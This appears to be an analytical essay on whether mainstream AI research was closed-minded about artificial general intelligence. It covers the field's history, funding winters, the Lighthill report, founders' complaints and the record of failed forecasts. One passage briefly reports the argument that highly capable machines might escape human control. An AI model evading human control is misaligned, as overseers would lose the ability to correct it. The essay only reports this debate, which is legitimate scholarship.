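# Is mainstream AI research closed-minded about artificial general intelligence?

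## What the accusation says and whom it accuses

Some researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) accuse their own field of refusing to take seriously its original goal of building a machine with general intelligence comparable to a person's. Several of the field's founders later made this complaint. A smaller group that formed in the 2000s around the phrase "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) has pressed it hardest. Its members include Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University in Philadelphia, and Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and entrepreneur. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for a 2006 symposium, Wang wrote that AI "is not what it should be". He argued that the mainstream worked on problems confined to one domain, when it ought to study general-purpose systems that adapt to their surroundings and cope with insufficient knowledge and resources.

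Taken literally, that is a complaint about what people chose to work on, but the accusers often mean something stronger. Wang (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction that he still revises, writes that human-level AI became "less taboo" as a topic only in the mid-2000s. A field can drop a project for good reasons and still listen to anyone who wants to revive it, so evidence that researchers dropped human-level AI isn't enough to show that the topic was taboo.

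### The terms

AGI, as most people loosely use the term, is a machine that can do roughly the full range of cognitive tasks that people can. "Human-level AI" is the older name for much the same goal. Narrow AI, by contrast, is a system designed for one task or a small family of tasks, such as playing chess or filtering spam. Goertzel (2008), in *Contemporary Approaches to Engineering Artificial General Intelligence*, used "narrow AI" for the task-specific work that he said had come to dominate the field.

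Beyond the loose sense of the term, definitions of AGI differ. TIME magazine describes AGI as an AI that can do practically any cognitive task a human can do. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives a version in which the machine can *learn* any such task. A system that knows no accountancy but could learn it as a trainee does would meet CSET's definition but not TIME's. Wang and Goertzel, in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book on the theory of AGI, don't refer to human performance and describe a general-purpose capability that extends to fundamentally new areas. They had earlier explained that they meant a machine with the potential to solve any problem given suitable experience, not one that solves every problem. *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (Bennett, 2025) requires a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist.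 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, points to other definitions, including the one in OpenAI's charter and a financial one that Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly share.

This matters for the accusation because two people can disagree about AGI while agreeing about what machines will be able to do. Fortune (2026) reports that some computer scientists avoid the term altogether because they think nobody has defined it or can measure it. Someone who declines to discuss AGI for that reason may still be willing to discuss what machines will be able to do. Wang himself partly agrees with these scientists. Since researchers have no agreed measure of AGI, he regards announcements that it has arrived, or will arrive in a given year, as personal opinions.

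### How a second word became necessary

The name "artificial intelligence" stood for an ambitious goal from the start. In August 1955, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed a workshop on "artificial intelligence" at Dartmouth College for the following summer. They conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Their topics included language, forming concepts and abstractions, creativity, and machines that improve themselves. Brooks (2018), a roboticist who spent much of his career at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), retells this history in *The Origins of "Artificial Intelligence"*. Early researchers chose games, logic and simulated worlds of toy blocks because they had few ways to connect a computer to sensors or motors. They hoped that progress there would carry over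 to human-level intelligence. Subfields then multiplied, each with its own problems, until nobody could follow them all.

Wang holds that the mainstream moved away from general-purpose systems in the 1970s and 1980s, partly because the problem had proved so hard. Brooks disagrees, saying that "general intelligence has always been the goal", even when particular results looked narrow.

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" first appeared outside this argument, in a paper about future arms races by Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland. *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997) used it for systems that would rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and replace human intelligence in nearly any industrial or military operation. The AI researchers who later popularized the phrase did not get it from him.

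They settled on the term around 2002. Goertzel recounts in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on approaches to broad, human-level AI under the provisional title "Real AI", which he knew was too controversial. He emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". "Strong AI" was already in use, but it implied that everyone else's systems were weak, which seemed needlessly insulting, and the philosopher John Searle had attached it to a thesis about whether machines have minds. Goertzel was lukewarm about the new phrase as well, noting that no real system will ever be totally general.

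The discarded title shows that Goertzel and Pennachin were at least tempted to imply that their colleagues' AI was not the real thing, so the new label carried a criticism from the start. It also carried a claim about timing, since the book that resulted, *Artificial general intelligence* (Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007), set AGI work apart as "explicitly focused on engineering general intelligence in the short term". By that standard, a researcher who wanted human-level machines but expected them in a century was not doing AGI, and someone who rejected AGI might have been rejecting only the schedule. Wang told Emerj, a publication on AI in business, that he at first found the phrase redundant because AI should be general by definition, and that he accepted the extra word only after realising that most people in the field no longer saw it that way.

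A community formed around the name, and about 40 researchers attended a workshop in 2006. An annual conference began in 2008 and a journal in 2009, and the group founded its own society. According to the conference's statement of purpose, posted on the video platform Underline, a new name was needed because mainstream AI had turned to problem-specific solutions. Wang says the researchers organised separately because mainstream AI did not widely accept their outlook. He may well be right, but separate institutions are weak evidence of this, because many other groups have formed them too. Brooks reckons that at least twenty or thirty split off from AI in the same way, two of them with his involvement, often to have their papers reviewed by people who knew the problems.

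### Who counts as the mainstream

Anyone who accuses "the mainstream" has to say who belongs to it. In the sociology of science, an establishment is a group that controls the money, equipment, training, publication outlets and jobs that other researchers need. *Development and Establishment in Artificial Intelligence* (Fleck 1982, better known from its 1987 reprint) traced how AI acquired one. A few centres, chiefly MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon in the United States and Edinburgh in Britain, came to control the field's funding, training and posts. Each kind of control strengthened the others. Research money bought computers, which were then scarce and expensive. The computers attracted doctoral students, who went on to fill posts elsewhere and judge the next round of work. Such an establishment can favour the topics its members already find interesting even if nobody conspires.

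James Fleck's study supports the claim that AI had gatekeepers, but it cannot settle whether they shut out general intelligence, because he wrote two decades before there was an AGI community to exclude. McCarthy and Minsky, who had set the general goal at Dartmouth, also helped to build the leading centres, which is awkward for the accusers. If the establishment later turned away from that goal, it did so under people who had proposed it, or under their students.

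People who looked like the establishment within AI could also look like overreaching enthusiasts to the rest of science. An AI winter is a period in which funding and interest fall after researchers fail to keep their promises. The archived overview *AI winter* dates the two main ones to 1974–80 and 1987–93. According to Technology's Stories, a publication on the history of technology, the field depended on such promises for funding but rarely kept them. In Britain, the first winter followed a critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill. The archive page *Lighthill 1973 Report* describes a massive loss of confidence among the academic establishment, including the funding body, that lasted almost a decade. In *Lighthill 17 years on*, Donald Michie, who had led AI work at Edinburgh and was on the losing side, called the outcome a "shotgun divorce" between the part of the field that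 studied the mind and the part that engineered useful systems.

Since the 2010s, company laboratories have joined the university centres and in some respects displaced them. Legg, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 with the stated aim of building AGI. By 2023, TIME reported, about 600 people, a quarter of its staff, belonged to an internal group for AGI enthusiasts. By 2026, according to Fortune, several leading AI companies with a combined market value above $1 trillion said they were racing toward AGI. The original accusation makes little sense against laboratories like these, and their critics are more likely to complain that they are closed to every route except their own. The accusation may still hold for university departments or journals, or for the field as it stood in 2005, so the answer depends on whose opinions count as mainstream.

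### Five things people call dismissal

Accusers use "dismissal" for at least five attitudes, and a person can hold any one of them without the rest.

- Denying that AGI is possible. Some critics claim to have proved that computers have fundamental limits which rule out human-like intelligence.
- Denying that it is near. Brooks told journalists in 2018 that AGI was not coming any time soon, while insisting that the whole field wanted it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in a 2025 lecture covered by R&D World, attacked the "trillion dollar bet" that it is close.
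- Rejecting it as a goal. A researcher may think general-purpose machines perfectly feasible and still prefer specialised ones, because they do each job better or because general ones would be dangerous.
- Rejecting a method. Bennett works on AGI, and argued in 2025 that large language models (networks trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next) would always struggle with novelty if researchers relied on size alone.
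- Refusing people a hearing. A reviewer who rejects a paper on seeing "human-level" in its title, without reading the argument, has done this.

Only the refusal of a hearing is closed-minded in itself. The other four are positions, and people hold them for good reasons, for bad ones, or because their colleagues do. Wang and Goertzel listed eight common objections to AGI and answered them in the proceedings of the 2006 workshop. "AGI is impossible" is about possibility, "it is too early" is mostly about nearness, and "AGI is dangerous" is about the goal. "AGI is already included in the current AI" is Brooks's position and hardly a dismissal. The objection that AGI is nothing but hype sounds most like a refusal to listen, but even that could be a considered judgement about a particular set of promises.

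Doubt about when AGI will arrive is easily retold as contempt for the idea. In 2011 Legg publicly gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028, a forecast he says he had reached a decade earlier. He told TIME that many people found such talk "completely bonkers", and that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most honoured researchers in the field, had thought him pretty crazy. By Legg's own account, Hinton and Bengio had doubted his date.

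### A test for open-mindedness

Scepticism is doubt that is based on reasons and would give way to evidence. Closed-mindedness is refusing to give a claim a fair hearing, or keeping a view whatever the evidence. You can sometimes tell which applies to a person by asking them, but a field has thousands of members, so it has to be judged by its conduct. An open-minded field changes its view when the evidence changes, applies the same standard to every topic, gives reasons that others can answer, and does not punish dissent. A field could meet all four conditions and still be wrong about AGI for forty years, or fail them and be right by luck. The same conditions apply to the accusers' own community.

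Whether researchers are responding to evidence depends partly on when they change their views. Hinton and Bengio abruptly revised their forecasts in 2023, to human-level AI within five to 20 years, which could be read as openness or as a very late concession. Two famous people are also a poor sample. It takes surveys of many researchers over many years to show whether views changed when new results came out or only after funding shifted.

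Brooks's criticism of AGI is harsh but fair under the same-standard condition. He counted 47 papers in ten years of the AGI journal and found none about a working system that displayed intelligence in any meaningful way. This demand would be suspicious if he had made it only of AGI, but in the same essay he says that Artificial Life and the simulation of adaptive behaviour, the two breakaway groups he had joined himself, had also failed at their early goals after almost thirty years.

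Others can answer a reason only if it is specific enough to argue against. Someone who says "It is too early to work on AGI" can meet this standard by saying what has to come first, because an opponent can then argue that it already exists or isn't needed. Someone who says "It is all hype" would need to name a result that would count against that claim.

Punishment is the hardest of the four to observe. People would lose grants, publications or posts because of their views rather than the quality of their work, and outsiders would struggle to tell which was the reason. Some of its effects may also go unrecorded, because people change their behavior in anticipation. Goertzel dropped "Real AI" as a title before any reviewer had objected to it. That is evidence that he expected his colleagues to object, but not that he was right.

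## The case that the field gave up its original goal

In 2003 Marvin Minsky, who co-wrote the Dartmouth proposal that gave the field its name, told an audience at Boston University that "AI has been brain-dead since the 1970s". *AI Founder Blasts Modern Research* (Wired News, 2003) reported his charge that researchers had stopped trying to build a machine that could think and act entirely on its own. He called "these stupid little robots" the worst fad and complained that graduate students were wasting three years of their lives soldering and repairing them instead of making them smart.

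As early as 1961, Minsky argued that a learning system would never manage very hard problems unless its builders first took it through easier ones. It would solve the first problem with whatever methods it started with, solve the next by combining the methods it had just learned, and so on. Otherwise the builders would have to supply advanced abilities at the start, or repeat something like the enormous search that evolution carried out. Nils Nilsson, a Stanford computer scientist who worked in AI for half a century, quotes the passage in his history of the field, *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence* (2010). Nilsson thought Minsky was exactly right. He wrote that the field had tried the alternatives, and that they had produced useful programs but no human-level AI.

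Minsky's remark about robots is weaker evidence that anyone had abandoned the goal. The best-known builder of small robots was Rodney Brooks, at Minsky's university. In a 2008 lecture, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, Nilsson listed the simulation of ever more complex organisms among six things that AI had tried on the way to human-level machines, with Brooks's insect-like robots as the example. Brooks had also suggested intermediate goals: a two-year-old's ability to recognise objects, a four-year-old's language, a six-year-old's dexterity and an eight-year-old's social understanding. If Minsky had Brooks in mind, he was disagreeing about method with someone who had much the same goal, though he may have been right that small robots were a poor use of students' time.

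### Respectability

Nilsson complained more carefully and for longer. In *Eye on the Prize* (1995), he described a major shift in the field, from seeking programs with the general problem-solving abilities of people to writing "performance programs", which were highly competent in one limited area. He wanted to keep these specialised programs and expected general ones to use them as tools, much as people do. He also believed that a revival of work on general programs was just beginning.

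By 2008 he sounded less hopeful. One of his lecture slides lists the fields where people were applying AI's techniques, including genomics, medicine and geology, and ends: "But Little Work is Being Done Toward HLAI. Why?" (HLAI was his abbreviation for human-level AI.)

Nilsson's best-known answer is that researchers worried about "respectability", and that this had "a stultifying effect on some AI researchers". He reported hearing colleagues say that people used to criticise AI for its flossiness (showiness), and that the field had now made solid progress and should not risk its good name. He thought they therefore concentrated on "weak AI", which provides aids to human thought, and moved away from "strong AI", which tries to mechanise human-level intelligence. He used "strong AI" to mean this engineering goal, not Searle's thesis.

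If Nilsson heard his colleagues correctly, this is a serious charge. Technical progress can persuade researchers who avoid human-level AI because it is too hard, but it will not persuade those who avoid it because of how it looks until other people's opinions change too. However, someone who says "let us not risk our respectability" may only mean that the field should stop promising what it cannot deliver, which would be a sensible lesson to draw from its history.

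Later writers have also made Nilsson's claim stronger. Nilsson wrote of "some" researchers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom quoted him in the book *Superintelligence* (2014) and suggested that a residual cultural effect "may" make "many" mainstream researchers reluctant to align themselves with grand ambitions. Ciro Santilli, who reproduces both passages on a personal website, writes that researchers in this century have been "very afraid of even trying" for AGI because they risk seeming like cranks. Someone who read only Santilli's version would think Nilsson had claimed far more than he did.

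Bostrom says that several other founders echoed Nilsson, including Minsky, John McCarthy and Patrick Winston, who directed MIT's AI laboratory for many years. That one line is weak evidence of Winston's view, but McCarthy left a vivid demonstration, described below, of what he thought specialised programs lacked.

### A test made of jobs

In 2005 Nilsson proposed what he called the employment test as a way to tell whether the field was getting closer to its goal. To pass it, programs must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do for pay, and the measure of progress is the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably. Nilsson meant every sort of work, skilled and unskilled. In his 2008 lecture he gave examples from an American list of more than 1,500 jobs, including roofer's helper, paralegal, dishwasher, and marriage and family counselor.

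Engineers could raise the score simply by building a separate machine for each job, but Nilsson thought the field was already doing too much of that kind of work. He therefore wanted a general system that people could teach as they would teach a new employee.

A challenge Nilsson had set in 1996 gives an idea of what this would involve. He asked for a robot to run errands in an ordinary office building with no adaptations for robots. It would have to do, or learn to do, anything the occupants might reasonably expect of a machine with its sensors and limbs. Nilsson doubted that its builders could foresee all these tasks, so the robot would sometimes have to learn or plan for itself. It also had to work for a year without returning to the factory for reprogramming.

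The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) considers Nilsson's employment test even more demanding than Goertzel's "robot college student test". A robot passes Goertzel's test by enrolling at a university, taking classes as people do and getting its degree.

Nilsson's test also shows, perhaps unintentionally, why general systems were hard to fund. A program that could learn a little of everything but do nothing to a professional standard would score zero, even though it might be a great advance. A program that only reads X-rays would also do poorly, but its builders could report a lower error rate every year.

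Nilsson ended the 2008 lecture with a chart of AI's progress that he credited to Peter Hart, a colleague from his early work on robots. The chart gives AI a human age that falls over time. It shows AI as a 40-year-old diagnostician around 1970 and a 20-year-old hot-rod driver by 2005. The last entry is the ten-year-old human, with question marks for a date.

### Why narrow systems might not add up

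In the same lecture, Nilsson listed skills that AI programs had acquired, such as playing games, recognising speech and giving expert judgements, and asked whether some combination of them would add up to human-level AI. He left the question open. People in the AGI community thought no combination would, and they could point to a problem that mainstream researchers had found themselves.

McCarthy's demonstration used MYCIN, a medical expert system (a program that applies rules collected from human specialists). As Nilsson tells it, McCarthy described to MYCIN an imaginary male patient who had undergone amniocentesis, a test done on pregnant women, and the program accepted the description. Its builders had given it specialists' knowledge but had seen no need to add that men don't get pregnant.

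Nilsson compares a person's knowledge to a tree, with common sense as the trunk and lower branches, and expertise as the upper branches. In these terms, MYCIN was an upper branch with nothing underneath. Combining it with a legal program and a chess program would produce three upper branches and still no trunk. The AGI community complained that hardly anyone was working on common sense, because each specialised program could function without it.

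A few people did work on it. In 1984 Douglas Lenat left Stanford for an industry consortium in Texas to build Cyc, a program meant to gain common sense from facts that its staff typed in by hand. Once it had enough of them, Cyc was supposed to read an encyclopedia and go on learning by itself. Lenat first thought this would take a couple of million general statements. He later told Nilsson that it was more like 200 million, at a time when Cyc had just over five million. The project is awkward for both sides, because it suggests that the problem was even harder than its supporters had thought, but it also continued through the second AI winter with an openly general goal.

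Goertzel made the AGI community's case against narrow systems most directly after he visited Google in 2007. In *Is Google Secretly Creating an AGI?* he concluded that it was not. He admired what Google did with its excellent programmers and huge amounts of data, but he thought AGI was "a deep conceptual problem" that had more to do with understanding cognition than with good code and masses of data. He quotes an unnamed AGI researcher who predicted that Google would produce "some cute toolbox with smart algorithms", interesting but far from AGI. Pei Wang's reasons were similar. He defined intelligence by how a system copes when its knowledge and resources fall short, and engineers usually design narrow systems so that this doesn't happen.

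These arguments explain why somebody might want to work on general intelligence directly, but they are weaker evidence that people who declined were closed-minded. A sponsor can check whether a translation program has improved far more easily than whether an applicant has understood the essence of cognition. Goertzel's confidence that code and data would not be enough was also an uncertain judgment about method, and the later success of large language models has cast serious doubt on it.

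### What happened to people who named the goal

Goertzel's recollection of being introduced before a talk on AGI at Google is one of the few detailed accounts from the time of how a leading company received the subject. Goertzel, who warns that he is paraphrasing from memory, says his host, Google's director of research Peter Norvig, told the audience that co-founder Larry Page had asked whether the company should be doing something about strong AI. Norvig then opened the planning software, modified it because its calendar didn't reach far enough, and entered "Human-level intelligence" under 2030. Within the hour, someone had added a Macintosh version, due 90 days later.

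Goertzel laughed along, but he suspected that putting the goal 23 years away was a way of leaving it to somebody else. The joke suggests that Norvig did not take the project seriously as something for Google to do in 2007, but not that he thought it impossible. He told Goertzel that he saw himself as building tools that would speed up the work of future AGI researchers, which is close to what Nilsson had hoped for in 1995. If this was a refusal to hear Goertzel out, it was a mild one, since Google gave him a room and an audience, its director of research introduced him, and some of the younger staff talked to him afterwards.

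Shane Legg's experience sounds rougher. The earlier quotation about people finding AGI talk "completely bonkers" comes from his account of interviewing job applicants at DeepMind. He told TIME that he would often bring up how soon AGI might arrive and what its dangers were, to see how applicants reacted. He wanted people who were comfortable thinking beyond the current state of the art. Evidently, enough applicants found the subject bonkers for this to be a useful filter. A laboratory that hires this way will fill up with people who don't react like that, so its members may overestimate how odd they seem to everyone else.

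Legg's career fits less well with a taboo. In 2003 he began a doctorate at an AI research institute in Lugano, Switzerland, where he wrote a thesis titled "Machine Super Intelligence". The title named an especially provocative version of the goal, yet by 2009 he had a research post at University College London, where he met Demis Hassabis. But his doctoral supervisor, Marcus Hutter, shared his interests, and one man's career can't show how academia treated everyone who had them.

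It is also unclear what people were laughing at. Nilsson wrote in 2010 that the idea of a "singularity", a moment when technological progress becomes unimaginably fast, had provoked much derision. He found some of the predictions of Ray Kurzweil, its best-known promoter, rather outlandish. The AGI community had close ties to these ideas. Goertzel was director of research at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and Legg had arrived at his forecast after reading one of Kurzweil's books. Someone who scoffed at an AGI talk could therefore have been reacting to Kurzweil's timetable. Nilsson himself distinguished Kurzweil's predictions from the prospect of human-level AI, which he expected, probably within the century, though he declined to be more exact.

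### How a field could come to avoid its own goal

Together, the critics' accounts give a chain of causes to explain why people who entered AI hoping to build thinking machines would stop saying so. Researchers promise too much, and sponsors withdraw when the results don't come. The remaining sponsors pay for work they can check, which favours narrow projects. Ambitious talk starts to look like more overpromising, so researchers avoid it, and their students learn from them what not to work on.

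Nilsson's history describes the start of this chain. In the early 1980s, sponsors in government and industry had greatly inflated hopes for AI, and Nilsson partly blames researchers, who had a motive to exaggerate. DARPA, the US defence research agency, cut its budget for basic AI and a related computing programme by about a third between 1987 and 1989, from $47 million to $31 million, according to figures Nilsson takes from Alex Roland. Some AI companies closed. Membership of the field's main scientific society, now called the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), shrank until it levelled off at between 4,000 and 5,000 in 1996.

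Where the money went matters more to the accusation than how much was cut. During the same cuts, DARPA gave Carnegie Mellon University more money for speech understanding and autonomous vehicles, where a sponsor can see whether this year's system beats last year's. Other research money went into databases, user interfaces and data mining, where AI was at most one component. Nilsson writes that researchers "began to be satisfied with adding bits of intelligence here and there". Frederick Hayes-Roth described the standard behind such choices in *What Works and What Doesn't?* (AI Magazine, 1997). He wrote that a field "ought to be able to demonstrate incremental progress", if not every day or every week, and he thought that many people in AI and many of its funders shared this value.

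This value is reasonable, and people can hold it without being hostile to general intelligence, but it puts an approach that needs ten years to produce results at a disadvantage. In *AI grand challenges AAAI 1996* (1996), a set of challenge problems for the field, one contributor complained that people had cut off promising lines of research too soon. The contributor also called AI's creations incredibly fragile compared with living things, which can often adapt to a new environment, and proposed challenges that would force researchers to invent general-purpose techniques.

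The explanation so far involves only money and patience, not stigma. The accusers' evidence for stigma starts with a panel at the AAAI's 1984 convention, which discussed how the field might avoid or survive a dark age. Its chair, Drew McDermott of Yale University, described deep unease among experienced researchers about what others expected of AI. He hoped to prevent an "AI Winter" by "disciplining ourselves and educating the public". He was worried about promises, and events soon proved him right. The accusers say, in effect, that this self-discipline outlasted its purpose, and that researchers who had learned not to promise human-level AI ended up not mentioning it.

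Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, have since described something like this from inside the field. They led the chapter on ethics and safety in a 2025 AAAI report on the future of AI research, written by a panel of 24 researchers. The society's outgoing president, Francesca Rossi, chaired the panel, according to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025). Conitzer and Russell write that AI went through several winters because of over-promising, and that other computer scientists often viewed it with scepticism. Until neural networks transformed the field in the 2010s, they say, even many machine-learning researchers avoided the words "artificial intelligence" and preferred to stress how rigorous their statistics were. The community learned to be careful and left speculation about the future to outsiders such as Bostrom.

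When some of those outsiders began to argue that highly capable machines might escape human control, Conitzer and Russell continue, the argument "clashed with the academic AI community's general aversion to futuristic speculation". Academics gave a bit more support to people who worked on immediate harms, such as unfair discrimination by algorithms. Conitzer and Russell also give an example of how badly the field could misjudge what was plausible. Only five years earlier, they say, most AI researchers would have laughed at the idea of steering a leading AI system with English sentences, for instance by telling it to choose the answer that sounds most like what a wise and peaceful person would say.

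This is the accusers' strongest testimony because it comes from the field's own professional society. But the aversion that Conitzer and Russell describe was only to speculating about future AI and its risks. A researcher could dislike such speculation and still work full time on making machines more general. The report also presents its findings as the opinions of the panel's members, not as the position of the AAAI. Russell has argued for years that the field neglects the dangers of advanced AI, so he is well informed about the aversion but is also a party to the dispute.

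It is also hard to tell why researchers avoided the label "AI". Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher, wrote in *Review of Superintelligence* (2016) that he had never seen himself as an AI researcher, although machine learning now seemed to be "the new AI". He could have been avoiding a disreputable word, but he could equally have meant what he said, because many people came to machine learning from statistics and had never wanted to build a mind.

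The claim that students were steered away has the least evidence. Minsky complained that graduate students were following a fashion for robots, but he did not say that anyone had warned them off thinking machines. A supervisor would normally give such a warning in private, leaving no record, so the lack of evidence doesn't count for much either way.

Stigma may have added nothing to the effects of the cuts and the preference for measurable results. Researchers may have worked on narrow problems because those had funding and because nobody knew how to make progress on the general one. If money had been the only obstacle, work on general intelligence should have picked up once AI recovered. Nilsson thought in 1995 that it was about to, but 13 years later he was asking why so little was going on. Either a lingering stigma or a lack of good ideas would explain the delay.

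His history of the field, published two years after the lecture, makes the delay look less complete. He writes there that human-level AI "is still the goal of many AI researchers" and describes many laboratory projects as supportive of that goal. One of them, STAIR, was working directly on his errand-running robot. DARPA, which had cut its AI budget sharply in the 1980s, was funding an attempt to build a machine that mimics about 100 million neurons, roughly twice as many as a rat has.

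### How far to trust the witnesses

The earlier testimony is much stronger evidence than the later testimony. Minsky, Nilsson and Goertzel complained at the time, before they could know how things would turn out. Legg spoke to TIME in 2023, and Conitzer and Russell wrote in 2025, after AI had attracted worldwide attention. People who succeed tend to remember being doubted, and they may forget the colleagues who were merely uninterested. A company founder like Legg also has a reason to say he was doubted, because it makes his success look like foresight.

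Goertzel had a commercial interest even in 2007. He ran a small AGI company, Novamente, so his readers might have wondered whether he was talking down a rival. He openly admitted that Google's indifference to AGI suited his business, though he wished for society's sake that Google would invest in it. He also said that he had looked for evidence against his view of Google and hadn't really found any, but he had made only a single visit.

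The older insiders had no need to make a name for themselves, but they had seen their own methods decline. Nilsson co-wrote a textbook on the logical foundations of AI in 1987, just when, as he later put it, the older approach based on manipulating symbols seemed to be running out of steam. When older researchers say that the young have abandoned the goal, they may partly mean that the young have abandoned the older generation's methods. Minsky's contempt for the little robots sounds like that, but Nilsson's complaint does not, since he was happy for people to pursue many approaches at once and praised several that were nothing like his own.

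Latanya Sweeney, then at Carnegie Mellon, published *That's AI?* (2003) a few months before Minsky's outburst. She surveyed the leading AI textbooks and found that 987 of the 996 works they cited, or 99%, were about getting computers to behave in mathematically ideal ways. Most people, she noted, expect AI to be about machines that behave like human beings. Her count supports the view that researchers' work had drifted away from what others took AI to be. It doesn't show that they had given up on generality, because a machine could be perfectly general and reason in a mathematically ideal way without resembling a person. Her count is also limited by its reliance on textbooks, which cover a field's work selectively.

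Some people in the establishment still talked about the goal. Also in 2003, Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of the specialised expert systems that the accusers blamed for the drift, called computational intelligence "the manifest destiny of computer science". He wanted the quest to understand intelligence to inspire future generations of computer scientists. If human-level ambition was embarrassing in 2003, Feigenbaum and Minsky were eminent enough not to care. A doctoral student or a young lecturer would have had more to fear, but almost none of this testimony comes from people in those positions. The closest example of someone whose career suffered is an unnamed friend whom Goertzel quotes, who interviewed at Google and did not end up working there. The friend's own account was that the interviewers were simply more interested in his programming than in his research.

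## The reply that scepticism was earned

Mainstream researchers have a good answer to much of this testimony. Their predecessors talked openly about human-level machines and predicted when they would arrive. Those dates passed without such machines, and the funders noticed. Later researchers may therefore have had good reason to worry about respectability, as Nilsson complained they did.

### The promises

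Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, made the most famous promise when he wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon*, an entry in an online list of AGI forecasts, takes the sentence from a 1965 book, which puts the deadline at 1985. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early forecasts to their original sources for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, dates the sentence to 1960. The prediction failed on either date. Simon had also said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty years. Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation, but a generation later he was calling the field brain-dead. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would be tackling the hardest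 problems in science by 1978. By 1970 he had moved his date for an "ultraintelligent machine" to 1994, give or take ten years.

People often make this record sound worse than it was. Simon also said that people would keep their greatest advantage in jobs such as rough manual work, face-to-face services and some kinds of problem solving, so he may not have meant that machines could completely substitute for people. The period's most extravagant quotation is probably false. In 1970 Brad Darrach, a journalist for Life magazine, quoted Minsky as promising "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years, but Minsky denied saying it. Darrach also called Alan Turing "Ronald", and one of the researchers he visited complained that he had described robot demonstrations that never took place.

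Many researchers never shared the founders' optimism. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, which Muehlhauser reproduces, only 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years. The largest group, 42%, expected them to take more than 50. No such machine existed by 2022, so the most cautious group was right. This helps the mainstream's case, since it suggests that many experts doubted the predicted dates before any funding collapsed. It also means that the whole field suffered for promises that a few prominent people had made.

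### Lighthill's verdict

The consequences came first in Britain, where the Science Research Council, the main funder of university science, asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician from outside AI, for his view of the field. He spent 39 working days on the task and charged £491.40, according to archival papers that the historian Agar (2020) describes finding in *What is science for?*.

The *Lighthill Report* (1973) divided AI into three parts. Lighthill approved in principle of advanced automation, such as machines that read printed characters, and of using computers to model the brain and nervous system. The third part, which fell between these two, was what he called building robots, by which he meant imitating some human ability without doing a useful job. He thought that only this part could make AI a single subject, and that it had disappointed people most.

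Lighthill's findings on generality hurt the founders' programme more than his classification did. After 25 years, he wrote, programs worked well only when their builders supplied a great deal of detailed knowledge about one problem. Programs meant to be general ran into the "combinatorial explosion", in which the number of ways to combine facts grows far faster than the number of facts. Ten items have about 3.6 million possible orders, and twenty have more than two quintillion. Yet respected scientists were still writing to him in 1972 that an all-purpose, human-scale intelligence was possible in the 1980s. He thought it wise to check such predictions against how earlier ones had turned out.

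The British government then ended support for AI research in all but two universities, according to a textbook history that Muehlhauser quotes. Funding returned only in the 1980s, through the Alvey national computing programme. American researchers had an easier time, and Nilsson counted 1975 to 1985 as boom years because sponsors still wanted practical applications.

Lighthill was not a neutral judge, however. Agar shows that the council gave him a preliminary steer, which the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) describes as "quite a strong" one. Agar also argues that Lighthill believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems. That belief made him likely to mark down work whose main purpose was to understand intelligence. He also made some poor forecasts, including that machine recognition of handwriting was completely out of reach. It later became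 routine.

In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, McCarthy replied that Lighthill's scheme left out AI's main subject, the study of how to represent information and solve problems, whether in brains or machines. But he then asked "Did We Deserve It?" and answered partly yes. Every now and then, he wrote, somebody invented a general scheme that was supposed to handle any problem once it had the relevant knowledge. Some of these inventors had published predictions based on their schemes, and the predictions had been wrong. McCarthy expected one such scheme to work eventually, and asked only that the inventors state their hopes more cautiously.

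The failed promises could justify McCarthy's position. He still believed in the goal but had learned to distrust announcements about it. If the rest of the field had been no more sceptical than that, its accusers would have little to complain about.

### How bad the forecasts were

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tried to measure how reliable such forecasts were. They used 257 published predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level machines, and reduced each date to a single year. Experts often differed by fifty years. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 put human-level machines 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33. Fifteen predictions had already failed, and those had clustered at about the same number of years ahead.

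Armstrong and Sotala also explained why experts would be bad at predicting when human-level AI will arrive. People develop good judgement when they make similar decisions repeatedly and soon find out whether they were right, but forecasters of human-level AI get no such feedback. Forecasters can estimate how long hard work will take, but hardly anyone can say when a missing idea will turn up. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century conjecture. Mathematicians seldom predicted when it would be proved, and people finally proved it in November 2026 with the help of AI.

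Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts predict no differently from amateurs, was a mistake. Grace (2016) noticed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that their public spreadsheet had no column for who was an expert. They had apparently used a column for whether a prediction rested on expert authority, so Ray Kurzweil and Rodney Brooks each appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala agreed they had made an error.

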